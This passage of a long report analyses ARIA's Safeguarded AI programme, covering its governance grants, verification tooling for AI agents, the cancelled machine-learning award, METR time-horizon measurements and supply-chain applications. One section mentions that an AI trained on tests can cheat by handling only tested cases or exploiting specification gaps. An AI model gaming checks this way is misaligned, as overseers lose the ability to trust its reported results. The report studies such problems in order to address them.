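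Ammann also lists CatColab among the works that motivate, ground or extend the programme. It is a collaborative environment for building formal models, made by the Topos Institute, where Myers works. CatColab is an example of software based on this mathematics, but its inclusion on a reading list doesn't mean it is the toolkit that ARIA promised.

### Who chooses the one in 10,000?

A verifier can check a limit on blackouts, but somebody has to decide what the limit should be. The original plan assigned this question to the machine-learning area, and by October 2024 ARIA had moved it to the tooling area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the August revision of the thesis, explained that several academic groups, rather than a single organisation, would study such questions openly, much as the theory teams did. As a result, the governance projects did not disappear with the machine-learning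 award a year later.

In the governance call, Dalrymple suggested extending the societal risk curve used in nuclear and aviation regulation. The curve sets the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. For example, a community might accept an accident that kills ten or more people once in a thousand years, but one that kills a thousand or more only once in a million years. This turns a public judgement into numbers that can go into a specification. People will disagree about the numbers, so he also invited work on how to deliberate about them and how to bargain when disagreement remains.

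ARIA funded six teams, the most that the call allowed for:

- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI studies AI systems that follow the law.
- Markus Brill of the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's preferences about safety.
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about AI specifications.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to build a research field around better formal models of society.
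- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations designs ways to govern organisations that develop advanced AI.
- Pascal Berrang, Giacobbe and Yang Zhang work on checking an AI system's safety without exposing private information.

The last of these projects could matter for the agreement between rivals in Dalrymple's 2024 model, because companies would be more willing to let a competitor check their certificates if the check revealed nothing about how their AI works.

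Dalrymple had hoped that the organisation chosen for the machine-learning work would write the governance teams' procedures into its bylaws. ARIA never chose an organisation, so Petropoulos's work lost its most obvious user. Other AI developers could still adopt the procedures, but ARIA has no contract that would let it require them to.

A second phase, worth £1m, would evaluate the finished technology's effects on society. Dalrymple expected to open the call for it around late 2026, when there would be something concrete to evaluate. ARIA's funding page listed no such call in early December. A few weeks of 2026 remain, but the technology is not yet finished.

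### A toolkit for fleets of AI agents

Until November 2025 the tools were meant to certify AI systems that control physical systems such as grids. Dalrymple then widened their purpose to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and knowledge that nobody has written down formally. The tooling calls, including their planned second phases, add up to about £24m. The £18m redirected from the cancelled machine-learning award would bring the area's total to about £42m, or roughly 70 per cent of the programme's budget.

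Dalrymple gave two reasons for the wider scope. The first was that he now expected AI to change society sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical industries. The second was that AI systems were becoming able to carry out long research tasks by themselves, and people needed a way to oversee that work.

He also hoped AI companies would use the tools to train their models. An AI that learns to write code by passing tests can cheat by handling only the cases in the tests. A proof has to cover every case, which makes cheating much harder, but an AI can still exploit a gap in the specification, as with the 59-minute power cuts.

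The new plan, which Ammann developed in May 2026, changed the theory little and the software more. She wanted models that do not need a finite number of states, but Dalrymple's 2024 list already included equations for quantities that vary continuously in space and time. The 2025 call had described human experts working with AI assistants, whereas Ammann expected AI agents to be the heaviest users of the software.

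If 200 agents are looking for a proof that a grid controller is safe, Ammann's design gives each agent its own copy of the model, so none has to wait for the others. The software stores models and proofs as structured objects, not as text, and keeps a record of failed attempts. When two agents' changes conflict, it identifies the requirement that the combination would break. An agent can add a theorem to the shared database only with a proof. After each addition, the software checks only what is new.

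If a reliable program checks every proof, people have less to do, but their part matters more because most of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, which they have to examine with great care. Ammann's plan for the interfaces therefore includes tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and ways for a small team to follow research that moves far faster than people are used to.

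She reported that the tooling area was fully funded. Dalrymple had promised to release the toolkit as open-source software, but in mid-2026 ARIA still described turning it into "open, usable infrastructure" as future work. The complete toolkit does not seem to have been available by December. The software contracts run until September 2027, so it is not yet late on the original schedule.

### Should prototypes have come first?

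Reviewers of the 2023 roadmap wanted small prototypes first, but Dalrymple began with the theory because most of the programme depended on it. He let the theory teams write experimental code, but not software for users. Ammann adds that building the tools around one existing modelling language would have limited from the start what they could describe.

Both phases of theory come to about £5.4m, only 9 per cent of the programme's budget, but the effect on the schedule was greater. The software call came ten months after the theory call, and the software teams then had a year to work out their requirements. More than half of the programme was over by the time they could build in earnest.

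The theory teams also had little to test their ideas on. Dalrymple thought it might eventually be possible to count how many test problems each method could handle, but he called such measures speculative, and the problems had to come from the applications teams, who started later. Until then he relied partly on a confidential survey in which the theory teams rated one another's work twice a year. Mathematicians can judge whether a colleague's framework is elegant and fits with their own, but they are less likely to notice that a grid engineer would never use it. A crude grid controller, modelled in an existing language and checked with an existing verifier, would have taken little effort and given the teams a concrete example to discuss.

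A successful toy would not have replaced the theory, however. A system of ten components can be small enough to check all at once, without a rule for combining certificates. The work of Capucci and Myers becomes useful when a system, such as a national grid, is too large to check that way. The toy would have provided little evidence about these large systems, which worried Dalrymple most.

The critics have since gained a stronger argument from software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proofs about compiled code need a model of the processor, but not of the weather or of a saboteur, so they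 are possible before anyone develops a language that combines all three.

ARIA's order of work was easier to defend for the programme Dalrymple announced than for the one Ammann took over. A common language is most valuable for systems like grids, where software, physics and chance interact. But Ammann chose to begin with cybersecurity, where engineers can already prove a great deal without a common language.

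## The machine-learning area: an £18m award cancelled before it was made

Besides the tools, the original plan required AI that would write the models, find the proofs and control the grid. ARIA set aside £18m, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, for one new organisation to supply this AI. It cancelled the competition for the award in autumn 2025 without choosing a winner.

### Four jobs for one frontier model

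The organisation would have trained copies of an existing frontier model for four jobs, which Dalrymple described in the August 2024 revision of his thesis.

The first was world modelling. For a power grid, a copy might read equipment ratings from spreadsheets, substation layouts from engineering drawings and fault rates from scientific papers, and propose a model that combines them. It would point out inconsistencies in the data and discuss parts of the model with human reviewers. Dalrymple aimed for levels 2 to 4 on the joint paper's scale for world models.

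He called the second job coherent reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the world model that don't contradict one another. An AI would contradict itself if it put the chance of a blackout in January at 2 per cent and the chance of one during the whole winter at 1 per cent. Exact calculation avoids such contradictions but may take far too long on a large model. Dalrymple suggested training a neural network to approximate the answers, or using one to steer an exact search.

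Safety verification, the third job, meant showing that a proposed controller would keep the probability of a violation below the limit. Developers could use proof certificates, and in the August revision Dalrymple also allowed estimates that are certain to be right only with unlimited computing power, provided that developers also search for the worst cases. This lowered the programme's standard to level 7 on the verifier's scale, one level below the weakest that he and his co-authors counted as strong. A team could therefore have met the objective without giving the grid's owner a strong guarantee.

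The last job was to train the controller itself. Dalrymple listed several ways in which a verifier could help:

- During training it can block unsafe actions, so that the controller never spends time learning from them.
- When a proof fails, it can return the case that broke it, such as a freezing evening with two power stations under repair, and training can then concentrate on cases like that.
- A fast verifier can check each action while the grid is running. If it cannot approve one, a backup controller takes over. The backup might keep more power stations in reserve, which costs more but is safe in a wider range of situations.

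All this was meant to end in a simulation where a certified controller did better than uncertified ones. Dalrymple's example of an uncertified competitor in the April 2025 call for proposals was a language model acting as an agent in a loop. That comparison would be too easy for a power grid, where the certified controller would have to replace conventional optimisation software that engineers have improved for decades.

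### An organisation with secrets to keep

The first version of the thesis divided the area into formal sub-areas, like those in tooling. Dalrymple warned in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) that this structure might change, and in August he replaced the sub-areas with four objectives for a single team. The objectives depend on one another, because training a controller to be verifiable requires a verifier, and building the verifier requires a world model for it to reason about.

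He also had a security reason for wanting one team. A method for making AI certifiably meet any specification would also work for harmful ones, such as an attacker's specification for a blackout. The machine-learning team would therefore work in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements and keep most of its inventions as trade secrets, while the tooling teams were to publish their code. A board would decide what to release and to whom.

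ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), which invited expressions of interest that August, described a UK organisation with a diverse board and money from other funders before the programme ended. By April 2025 the conditions were stricter, and the host had to be a non-profit. Dalrymple excluded companies and universities from hosting directly because he did not expect them to meet his standards of governance and security, although either could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board. Applicants also had to show conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, equal to a fifth of ARIA's grant.

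The application form indicates the priorities for the main award. Dalrymple allowed up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation. Applicants had to explain, for example, how they would stop future profits from changing the mission, choose and replace board members, and keep inventions from passing to another owner.

These are sensible questions to ask people who may end up holding dangerous technology, but they also reduced the number of plausible applicants. A team needed frontier researchers, excellent security and skill at raising money, and its members had to be willing to work for a British non-profit when AI companies also wanted to hire them. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether the area would attract strong enough participants to the UK.

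### Two years, on paper

ARIA ran the competition in two phases so that applicants could get paid to write a serious proposal before it committed £18m.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Request for expressions of interest | August 2024 |
| First-phase call opens | 2 April 2025 |
| First-phase applications close | 30 April 2025 |
| Applicants hear the result | 30 May 2025 |
| Call for the £18m award opens | 25 June 2025 |
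| Applications for the award close | 1 October 2025 |
| Interviews with shortlisted teams | November 2025 |
| Applicants hear the final decision | 17 November or December 2025 (the call gives both) |
| The winner's work | Start of 2026 to end of 2027 |

The first phase offered £1m in total to at most five teams for three and a half months of planning. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people and could discuss its ideas with Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice. A team that missed the April deadline had until 17 August to send in a shorter proposal. If the proposal was good enough, the team could get a meeting but no money. Anyone could apply for the main award.

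In June Dalrymple wrote that he had funded "a handful of teams". ARIA does not seem to have named them, and none of their proposals appears to be public. This is a pity, because the proposals should contain several worked-out plans for governing an organisation that builds dangerous AI. Applicants were free to publish those plans, and now that the award has been cancelled, they no longer have a competitive reason to keep them private.

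Two years was a tight schedule for the main work. The software teams were not due to finish until August or September 2027, so the winner would have had the complete tools for only the last three or four months. It would also have been hiring staff and setting up a secure laboratory. The applications teams were due to deliver working products or pilots using the winner's AI at the end of 2027. The winner could have produced a simulated controller by then, but products that relied on it would probably have been late.

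### A decision made in conversation

ARIA published its explanation on 28 November 2025, but it had probably made the decision about two months earlier. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple recalled that the decision came very close to the closing date for applications, which was 1 October unless ARIA had extended it.

Dalrymple had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Until then it had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could. He quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him.

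Dalrymple explained that a dedicated team had become much less valuable than when the programme began, because he now expected many of the capabilities it would develop "to come online soon by default". Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected.

His estimate still left a fair chance that one of the teams would have been good enough. ARIA had told applicants in April that it might fund nobody, so it could have read the proposals and then rejected them all. That would have taken the reviewers some weeks and delayed the new plan a little.

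It would also have produced useful evidence about whether the award was still worth making. Dalrymple had asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf AI already did on each of the four objectives, and to predict how those measurements would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work. Stopping before the forecasts arrived made sense if he was already confident that the award was no longer worth making, or if he thought it unfair to have people finish 50-page proposals that he would probably turn down. He did not say how strong the first-phase teams were, so a lack of strong teams may also have contributed to the decision.

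People in the programme soon saw it differently. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, written for his blog Azimuth during a programme meeting in Edinburgh on 20 November 2025, the mathematician John Baez said the project was "not about building an AI". He called it a way to specify jobs for an AI and check that the AI had done them. A year earlier, adapting a frontier model had been the largest single item in the plan.

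### What METR measured

Dalrymple's main evidence, apart from his own impressions, was METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It is not how long the AI can work, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

METR has experts attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as

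p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time an expert needs, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The table gives METR's estimates for several models, in minutes, with the 95 per cent ranges in brackets. The last column comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added tasks and doubled the number of long ones.

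| Model | METR added it | First set of tasks | Larger set, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

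In March 2025 METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5's horizon would be about 100 minutes. METR measured 138, but one such result proves little, because 100 is well within the uncertainty range of that estimate. Dalrymple relied instead on a run of four or five models, which is better evidence. However, METR tested them all on much the same tasks, so any peculiarity in the tasks would affect every result.

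Later data supported Dalrymple. On the larger set of tasks, METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, so the best model available when Dalrymple made his decision was probably more capable than METR had then estimated.

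The decision depends heavily on which trend is assumed. If the horizon was 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 44 hours by the end of 2027, roughly a working week. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. A research team would still have plenty to add to an AI that can manage a week's work half the time, but two years of funding would be much harder to justify if ordinary models could soon do months of the team's work.

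METR can no longer place frontier models precisely on this measure. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less and that frontier models could already complete many of them. Even the larger set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. As models become able to complete more of the tasks, the choice of statistical method matters more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

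METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May 2026, the date of the last update listed there. It warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests that the model was near or beyond that point. If so, the horizon had grown more than fivefold in under six months. A month after publishing forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, a METR employee wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

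So Dalrymple was right that AI was improving faster than expected, but this does not establish that it was improving at the four jobs. METR's tasks are well specified and can be scored by a computer, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work. Proof search resembles METR's tasks, because a checker either accepts or rejects a proof. World modelling does not, because no automatic test will detect that an AI has left out the software fault shared by two safety relays.

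A checker also makes an unreliable AI more useful. If an agent finds a proof half the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail only about one time in a thousand, and the checker rejects the failures. In practice, attempts are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and never succeeded on another third, so retrying would help only with the rest. Even when retrying doesn't help, the checker still keeps false proofs from being accepted. If an AI writes a good world model half the time, its users have to find out for themselves which models are good.

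### The proofs arrived

AI could already find machine-checked proofs before ARIA opened the competition. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems by hand into Lean, a formal language. AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean, and a program checked them. Dalrymple planned the same division of labour for the gatekeeper.

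Proofs about software have also improved since then, which is the clearest support for Dalrymple's forecast. Anthropic's work with Theorem, published in October 2026, covered 123 open-source libraries that people use and did not require ARIA's £18m. Much of the capability for proofs of this kind had arrived by default within a year of his interview, well before the winning team was due to finish.

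ARIA says on its programme page that AI agents write software far faster than engineers can, and that the ability to check it has fallen behind. It is paying eight teams to find out whether AI can produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The remaining problem is partly scale and partly deciding what to prove.

### The controllers did not

The planned demonstration would have to combine in one system a neural controller large enough to be useful, a realistic world model of something like a national grid, and a proven limit on the probability of failure. It would then have to outperform an uncertified controller. ARIA has announced no such result, and no one else appears to have published one.

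Some related theory work continues. ARIA's list of active projects in August 2026 still included one on certifying AI agents that act in the world, led by Alessandro Abate at the University of Oxford. Radu Calinescu's team at the University of York was working on a framework for modelling, verifying and designing systems that involve chance, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey were working on a logic for verified machine learning. A project on faster verification of neural networks had closed. These teams may develop methods that a controller would need, but ARIA gave them small grants for theory, not funding to train a large controller and compare it with its competitors.

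Better proof search is not enough to close the gap. As Dickson had objected, it does not supply the world model. It also cannot find a certificate for a controller that is unsafe in some rare state, because none exists, and even a safe controller may have no certificate short enough to find. Somebody has to retrain the controller until it is both safe and easy to verify, which is why Dalrymple made training one of the four jobs.

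AI companies also have more reason to work on proofs than on world models. Mathematics and code supply millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes them good training material. By contrast, experts need months to build a world model of an electricity grid, and it yields only one problem.

Yet the missing controller is only weak evidence that such controllers are hard to make, because ARIA withdrew funding from the one team that was going to try to make one. An AI agent that can do weeks of software work might by now be able to write a grid simulator, train a controller in it and look for a barrier certificate. Dalrymple's forecast was about capabilities, and it could still prove right for controllers. Even then, somebody would have to choose the grid, pay for the computing and persuade engineers to audit the model.

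Dalrymple had wanted applicants to record, as a baseline, how well off-the-shelf AI performed on each of the four objectives. Repeating those measurements every six months after the cancellation would have cost ARIA little and would now show which of the four capabilities had arrived. ARIA has not published any such measurements.

### The money and the missing organisation

ARIA redirected the effort to the tooling area, where the money would help pay for a broader toolkit. On the published figures, the full £18m cannot have stayed there. The tooling calls come to about £24m, and ARIA has since committed £22m to cybersecurity projects. Adding the £18m brings the total to £64m, which exceeds the programme's £59m budget before counting the first applications teams. Unless ARIA spent less on other calls than it offered, some of the £18m has in effect gone to cybersecurity.

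There was a good case for moving it. A frontier model adapted in early 2026 would probably have been worse at finding proofs than the ordinary models on sale by late 2027, and much of the work of adapting it would have been wasted. A proof checker or a modelling language stays useful when a new model comes out, and becomes more useful if the new model is better at using it.

The secure laboratory had lost some of its purpose too. Early in 2026, while explaining a related change to the applications area, ARIA said that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not be made openly available. Much of the elaborate governance had rested on that hypothesis. If attackers can get powerful AI elsewhere, protecting one British organisation's methods prevents less harm.

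The main loss was the test of whether an AI system with a safety proof could compete economically. A certified controller that beat its uncertified rivals would have provided direct evidence that it could, which a better theorem prover does not. The programme has given people who doubted in 2024 that safe AI could compete little reason to change their minds.

The winner was also supposed to sign off the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in August or September 2027. ARIA does not appear to have said who will maintain the code instead. This is a practical problem because the software is meant to become a common standard, and the planned handover is now less than a year away.

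The cancellation means that companies still control the most powerful AI for finding proofs and decide who may use it. A non-profit with a public-interest board would have made such decisions differently, but it would still have depended on another developer, because the plan was to start from a copy of that developer's frontier model. It could not have trained its own with £9m a year from ARIA.

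ARIA designed the four jobs as a package and cancelled them as one. Ordinary progress in AI was a strong reason to stop funding proof search, but a much weaker reason to stop funding a verified controller. A smaller award could have funded the controller alone and used commercial models to find the proofs. This would have cut most of what the companies were going to build anyway, while keeping the experiment they had little reason to run.

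## The applications area: from power grids and clinical trials to a cancelled second phase

Dalrymple wanted the applications area to end with an organisation keeping a verified controller in production. In the August 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple described this as a stretch goal, with an operator in some critical field using a safeguarded system in its operations by 2028.

The field also had to be valuable. Dalrymple asked for benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in the revised thesis, and billions in total in the call. The two figures roughly agree, because £100m a year forever is worth about £1.9bn today at the discount rate in his game-theory model.

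Besides value, settled science, predictability and an existing method for comparison, he had three criteria for a suitable field:

- Its problems range in size from trivial to beyond present methods.
- Unreliability is what currently keeps AI out.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.

The range of sizes lets a team see where a method stops working. A grid team could start with three generators, which an engineer can check by hand, and work up to a national network. Some of Dalrymple's suggested fields met the other criteria less well. Weather is a standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions, and nobody has a settled theory of how people behave around robots.

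He left out software verification, although he thought it "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper. Checking a program needs no separate model of the physical world. But ARIA exists to change people's views of what is possible, and he believed the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. About eighteen months later, ARIA moved the area's main focus to cybersecurity.

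### Test problems for the whole programme

Dalrymple had moved this call forward to check early that the tools would be useful. If the applications had come last, the other teams would have spent years building tools without a realistic problem to try them on. The earlier call also meant that the applications teams' specifications would become the benchmarks for the entire programme, and that one or more of those teams would judge how well the machine-learning organisation had done.

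ARIA had planned to open the call in early summer 2024, according to the advance notice copied in *ARIA Safeguarded AI*, a page on the tender-tracking site Stotles. The call opened on 7 August and closed on 2 October, and ARIA was due to answer applicants on 18 November. Companies could apply to develop products, and potential buyers could apply to advise them.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
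| Money | £5.4m | £8.4m or £8.2m (the call gives both) |
| Teams | About ten planned, nine funded | Two to four, working full-time |
| Timing | Up to 15 months, ending by March 2026 | Selection in early 2026 |
| Work | Customer needs, data, test problems, models and specifications | A proof of concept, then a deployable product |
| Tools | Models written by hand or taken from elsewhere | Prototypes from the tooling and machine-learning areas |

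ARIA's tender notice confirms the 15-month contracts and the estimate of two to four teams for the second phase. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the number of first-phase teams at nine. If ARIA spent the whole budget, those teams received an average of £600,000 each. A second-phase team would have had between £2m and £4m.

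Even with that money, the second phase would have been rushed. Teams chosen in early 2026 would have had less than two years to turn a hand-written model into a product that an operator trusted. They would also have had to work with unfinished tools.

### A million chargers

SAGEflex, one of the nine teams, returned to the programme's recurring example, the power grid. Led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford, the team looks at the edge of the grid, where Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Small changes in when these devices run could free as much energy as several big power plants produce, but a central controller could not manage them all. The team proposed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns to make its own decisions while coordinating with the others.

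A guarantee for one device does not carry over to a million. Suppose a million cars charge at 7 kilowatts each, and every charger has learned to start when the price drops. If they all start together, demand rises by 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear power stations. The grid may then fail even though no charger has malfunctioned.

Morstyn saw the lack of rigorous safeguards as the fundamental obstacle to the power industry adopting AI. His team planned to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems, and a software platform for designing and comparing controllers. These would help somebody train a safe controller. Even if the project achieved everything it planned, a grid operator would still need a trained controller, a certificate for it and a trial on real equipment before deployment.

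A second Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, concerns AI that manages business processes. It uses PRISM, the modelling language from the 2023 roadmap. Parker helped to create PRISM, and its software can already calculate the probability that a modelled process reaches a bad state, so part of the work needed for the guarantee is already done. Yoshida and Parker planned to build a workflow and benchmarks for evaluating automated systems, and to try the methods with companies. This would check other people's AI, but a company would still have to put a checked system into operation.

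### Keeping a vaccine cold

HASH, the software company that also designs interfaces for the programme, has published the fullest account of a first-phase project. In *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), it announced that it had begun working with Yoshida, Parker and their Oxford colleague Adrián Puerto Aubel to find out where AI with a safety guarantee could help manage the supply of medicines.

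The researchers started by interviewing practitioners. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) gave early findings from interviews with more than 35 of them. According to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, by the end of 2025 the team had held over a hundred interviews with more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies. The team had also built a library of supply-chain processes, translated them into mathematical models with Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams, and generated artificial data for testing.

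The report describes six uses, from choosing suppliers to planning factories ten years ahead. One is managing a refrigerated shipment of medicine. The world model contains the conditions expected on each leg of the journey, the possible detours, how quickly the medicine degrades and the stock available to replace it. The controller can let the lorry continue, stop it at a cold store, change its route or send a replacement.

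Suppose a vaccine must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and its container is at 6°C and warming by a quarter of a degree an hour, so it will reach the limit in eight hours. The journey has six hours left, but on 5 per cent of trips the border adds more than two hours. A detour to a cold store reduces the risk of overheating to 0.3 per cent but delays the delivery by a day. If the specification allows a risk of at most 1 per cent, the controller may minimise cost only among actions that meet that limit, so it has to choose the cold store even though continuing would be cheaper.

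HASH models such a journey with an extended kind of Petri net. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's founder, explains it in a later post on a notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, a software research lab. A token represents the batch and jumps between places such as "vehicle", "warehouse" and "quarantine". While the token is in one of these places, the batch's temperature and remaining shelf life keep changing. The model therefore covers both logistics and physics, and analysts can use it to simulate a plan or search for forbidden states.

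The safety rules in HASH's report need more work. One forbids the system from recommending any action that increases the risk of a shipment leaving its temperature range. Read literally, this would rule out sending a replacement, even if patients would otherwise go without, because a second batch on the road adds to the total risk. Another rule requires the system always to detect a breach, which no controller can guarantee if a sensor fails. In his later post, Vilkinsons treats such rules as certified up to a small probability of violation. That makes them achievable, but somebody still has to choose the probability and say what the added risk is measured against.

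The field easily meets the value criterion. HASH cites an estimate that the pharmaceutical industry loses more than $35bn a year because products get too warm or too cold. Preventing 1 per cent of those losses would save $350m a year.

### Four steps before there is an action to check

HASH expects a company to reach a safeguarded system in six steps:

1. Bring together data from its separate systems.
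2. Write down how its staff make decisions.
3. Monitor operations with narrow, low-risk tools.
4. Predict problems.
5. Recommend actions, which people approve or reject.
6. Let the system carry out suitable actions itself.

A guarantee about a controller's actions can apply only from the fifth step. HASH thinks the best uses are systems that propose specific actions, but it found that most companies were too early in their use of AI to start with such systems.

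Many interviewees wanted to approve and edit an AI's proposals rather than move to full automation soon. When a proposal came without reasons, they often redid the analysis by hand, even if the AI's error rate was low. A proof certificate could save only some of that work, because it can establish that a plan is safe without showing why it is better than another safe plan.

The interviews also bear on how long deployment would take. HASH names five obstacles to a pilot:

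- Usable data are hard to get, and some exist only on individual factory machines.
- Much of the knowledge behind decisions is in experts' heads.
- Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share what they know.
- Companies restrict the use of confidential data.
- Some are too busy replacing their main business software to try anything else.

A better theorem prover wouldn't remove any of these. AI could help interview experts and tidy data, but it can't make a supplier open its records. This is good evidence for Dickson's view that proofs are not the slow part, and it comes from a team that wants the approach to succeed. But it covers only one industry, and a firm that already models its operations in detail, as grid operators do, might complete the first four steps much faster.

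Artificial data let HASH build a prototype despite the shortage of real data, but HASH acknowledges that such data cannot show that a model matches a real company's supply chain.

At the end of 2025 HASH was still planning its pilots with multinational firms for 2026. Since then its modelling library, Petrinaut, has become part of its commercial platform, so the project has produced usable software. HASH has not reported a controller that runs at a drug company under a checked certificate. Going by HASH's own list of steps, such a system still seems some way off, because a pilot that recommends actions to human planners would have reached only the fifth step.

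### Why ARIA dropped the second phase

ARIA was due to choose the second-phase teams in early 2026, but a few months after cancelling the machine-learning award, it announced that it would not open the call. It explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and that this had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good, for example by finding software flaws that a defender could fix or an attacker could exploit.

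ARIA explained that the applications were meant to demonstrate a "deployment API" that would be much less risky than a "general-purpose chat API". An API is an interface that lets one program use another. A customer can ask a powerful model for almost anything through a chat API, and the developer has to hope that its safeguards catch the dangerous requests.

ARIA did not describe the alternative in detail, but the gatekeeper workflow suggests how it would work. A grid company would supply a world model and a safety specification, and would receive a controller for its grid, along with a certificate. The company would never have direct access to the powerful model that helped produce them, so nobody there could ask that model to design a virus.

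Deployment APIs protect the public from misuse only if people can't get an equally powerful model some other way. Suppose nine out of ten developers switch to them. Accidents might fall by about nine-tenths, because most customers would be using certified systems, but deliberate attacks might hardly fall at all, because an attacker would go to the tenth developer. Dalrymple's 2024 strategy therefore called for the world to use frontier AI "only via assemblages that provide quantitative safety guarantees". A profitable demonstration might have persuaded developers to sell certified systems instead of releasing dangerous models, but it could no longer do so once those models were out.

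ARIA did not name the models it had in mind or define "openly available". If it meant that anyone can download them, the argument is strong, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The argument is weaker if ARIA meant that anyone can pay to use them, because a developer can still monitor its customers, refuse requests and withdraw the service, and a safer way of selling access could replace the present one.

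Under either meaning, the hypothesis has little to do with the sceptics' claim that nobody would use a provably safe system, which the applications area was meant to refute. A grid company's reasons for wanting such a system do not depend on what attackers can download, and a dependable grid is worth more if attackers are better equipped. ARIA gave a better reason for the change when it argued that its remaining effort would do the most good in cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent. That justifies working on cybersecurity first, but it leaves open whether anyone would run a certified controller in a physical system.

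The second-phase teams also faced a practical difficulty that ARIA did not mention. They were supposed to use AI from the machine-learning organisation, which would now never exist. They could still have done the work with commercial models and early versions of the toolkit, but it would have been harder than the second phase Dalrymple had planned.

The stretch goal for 2028 does not count as missed, because ARIA withdrew the plan about two years before the goal was due. HASH's progress by then suggests that the goal would have been difficult to meet. After a year's work, HASH had models, artificial data and willing partners, but it had not begun its pilots. Another team may have been further ahead, and an operator with better data might have moved faster.

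### What became of the nine teams

ARIA let all the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. This was a small commitment, since the original call required them to finish by the end of March 2026. ARIA also said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, and would contact them directly. It does not appear to have named any. Vilkinsons writes that HASH still leads work on applying the programme's technology in production settings. This may mean that HASH got an extension, though the work could also fall under its contract for interfaces.

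The test problems could remain useful after the projects end. The teams wrote them partly for a machine-learning organisation that ARIA never chose, but the tooling teams can still use them, and others could use them to measure how well ordinary AI models now write world models. Outsiders may not get access, however, because under the call each team owns the models it creates, and ARIA asked only for a licence to use the teams' data in research within the programme.

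ARIA now describes the area as "repurposed". In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann still listed energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as fields to enter as the tools mature, and asked whether progress would justify another applications call in 2027. The first call allowed about five months from its opening to the deadline for signing contracts. On the same timetable, teams answering a call that opened in January 2027 would start in June, about six months before the programme ends.

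## The 2026 plan: cybersecurity and an end date of 2027

The programme began turning to cybersecurity while Dalrymple was still director. In November 2025 he told ARIA that his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals along dedicated wires. Many of these links now use the internet, and AI is making more people capable of attacking them.

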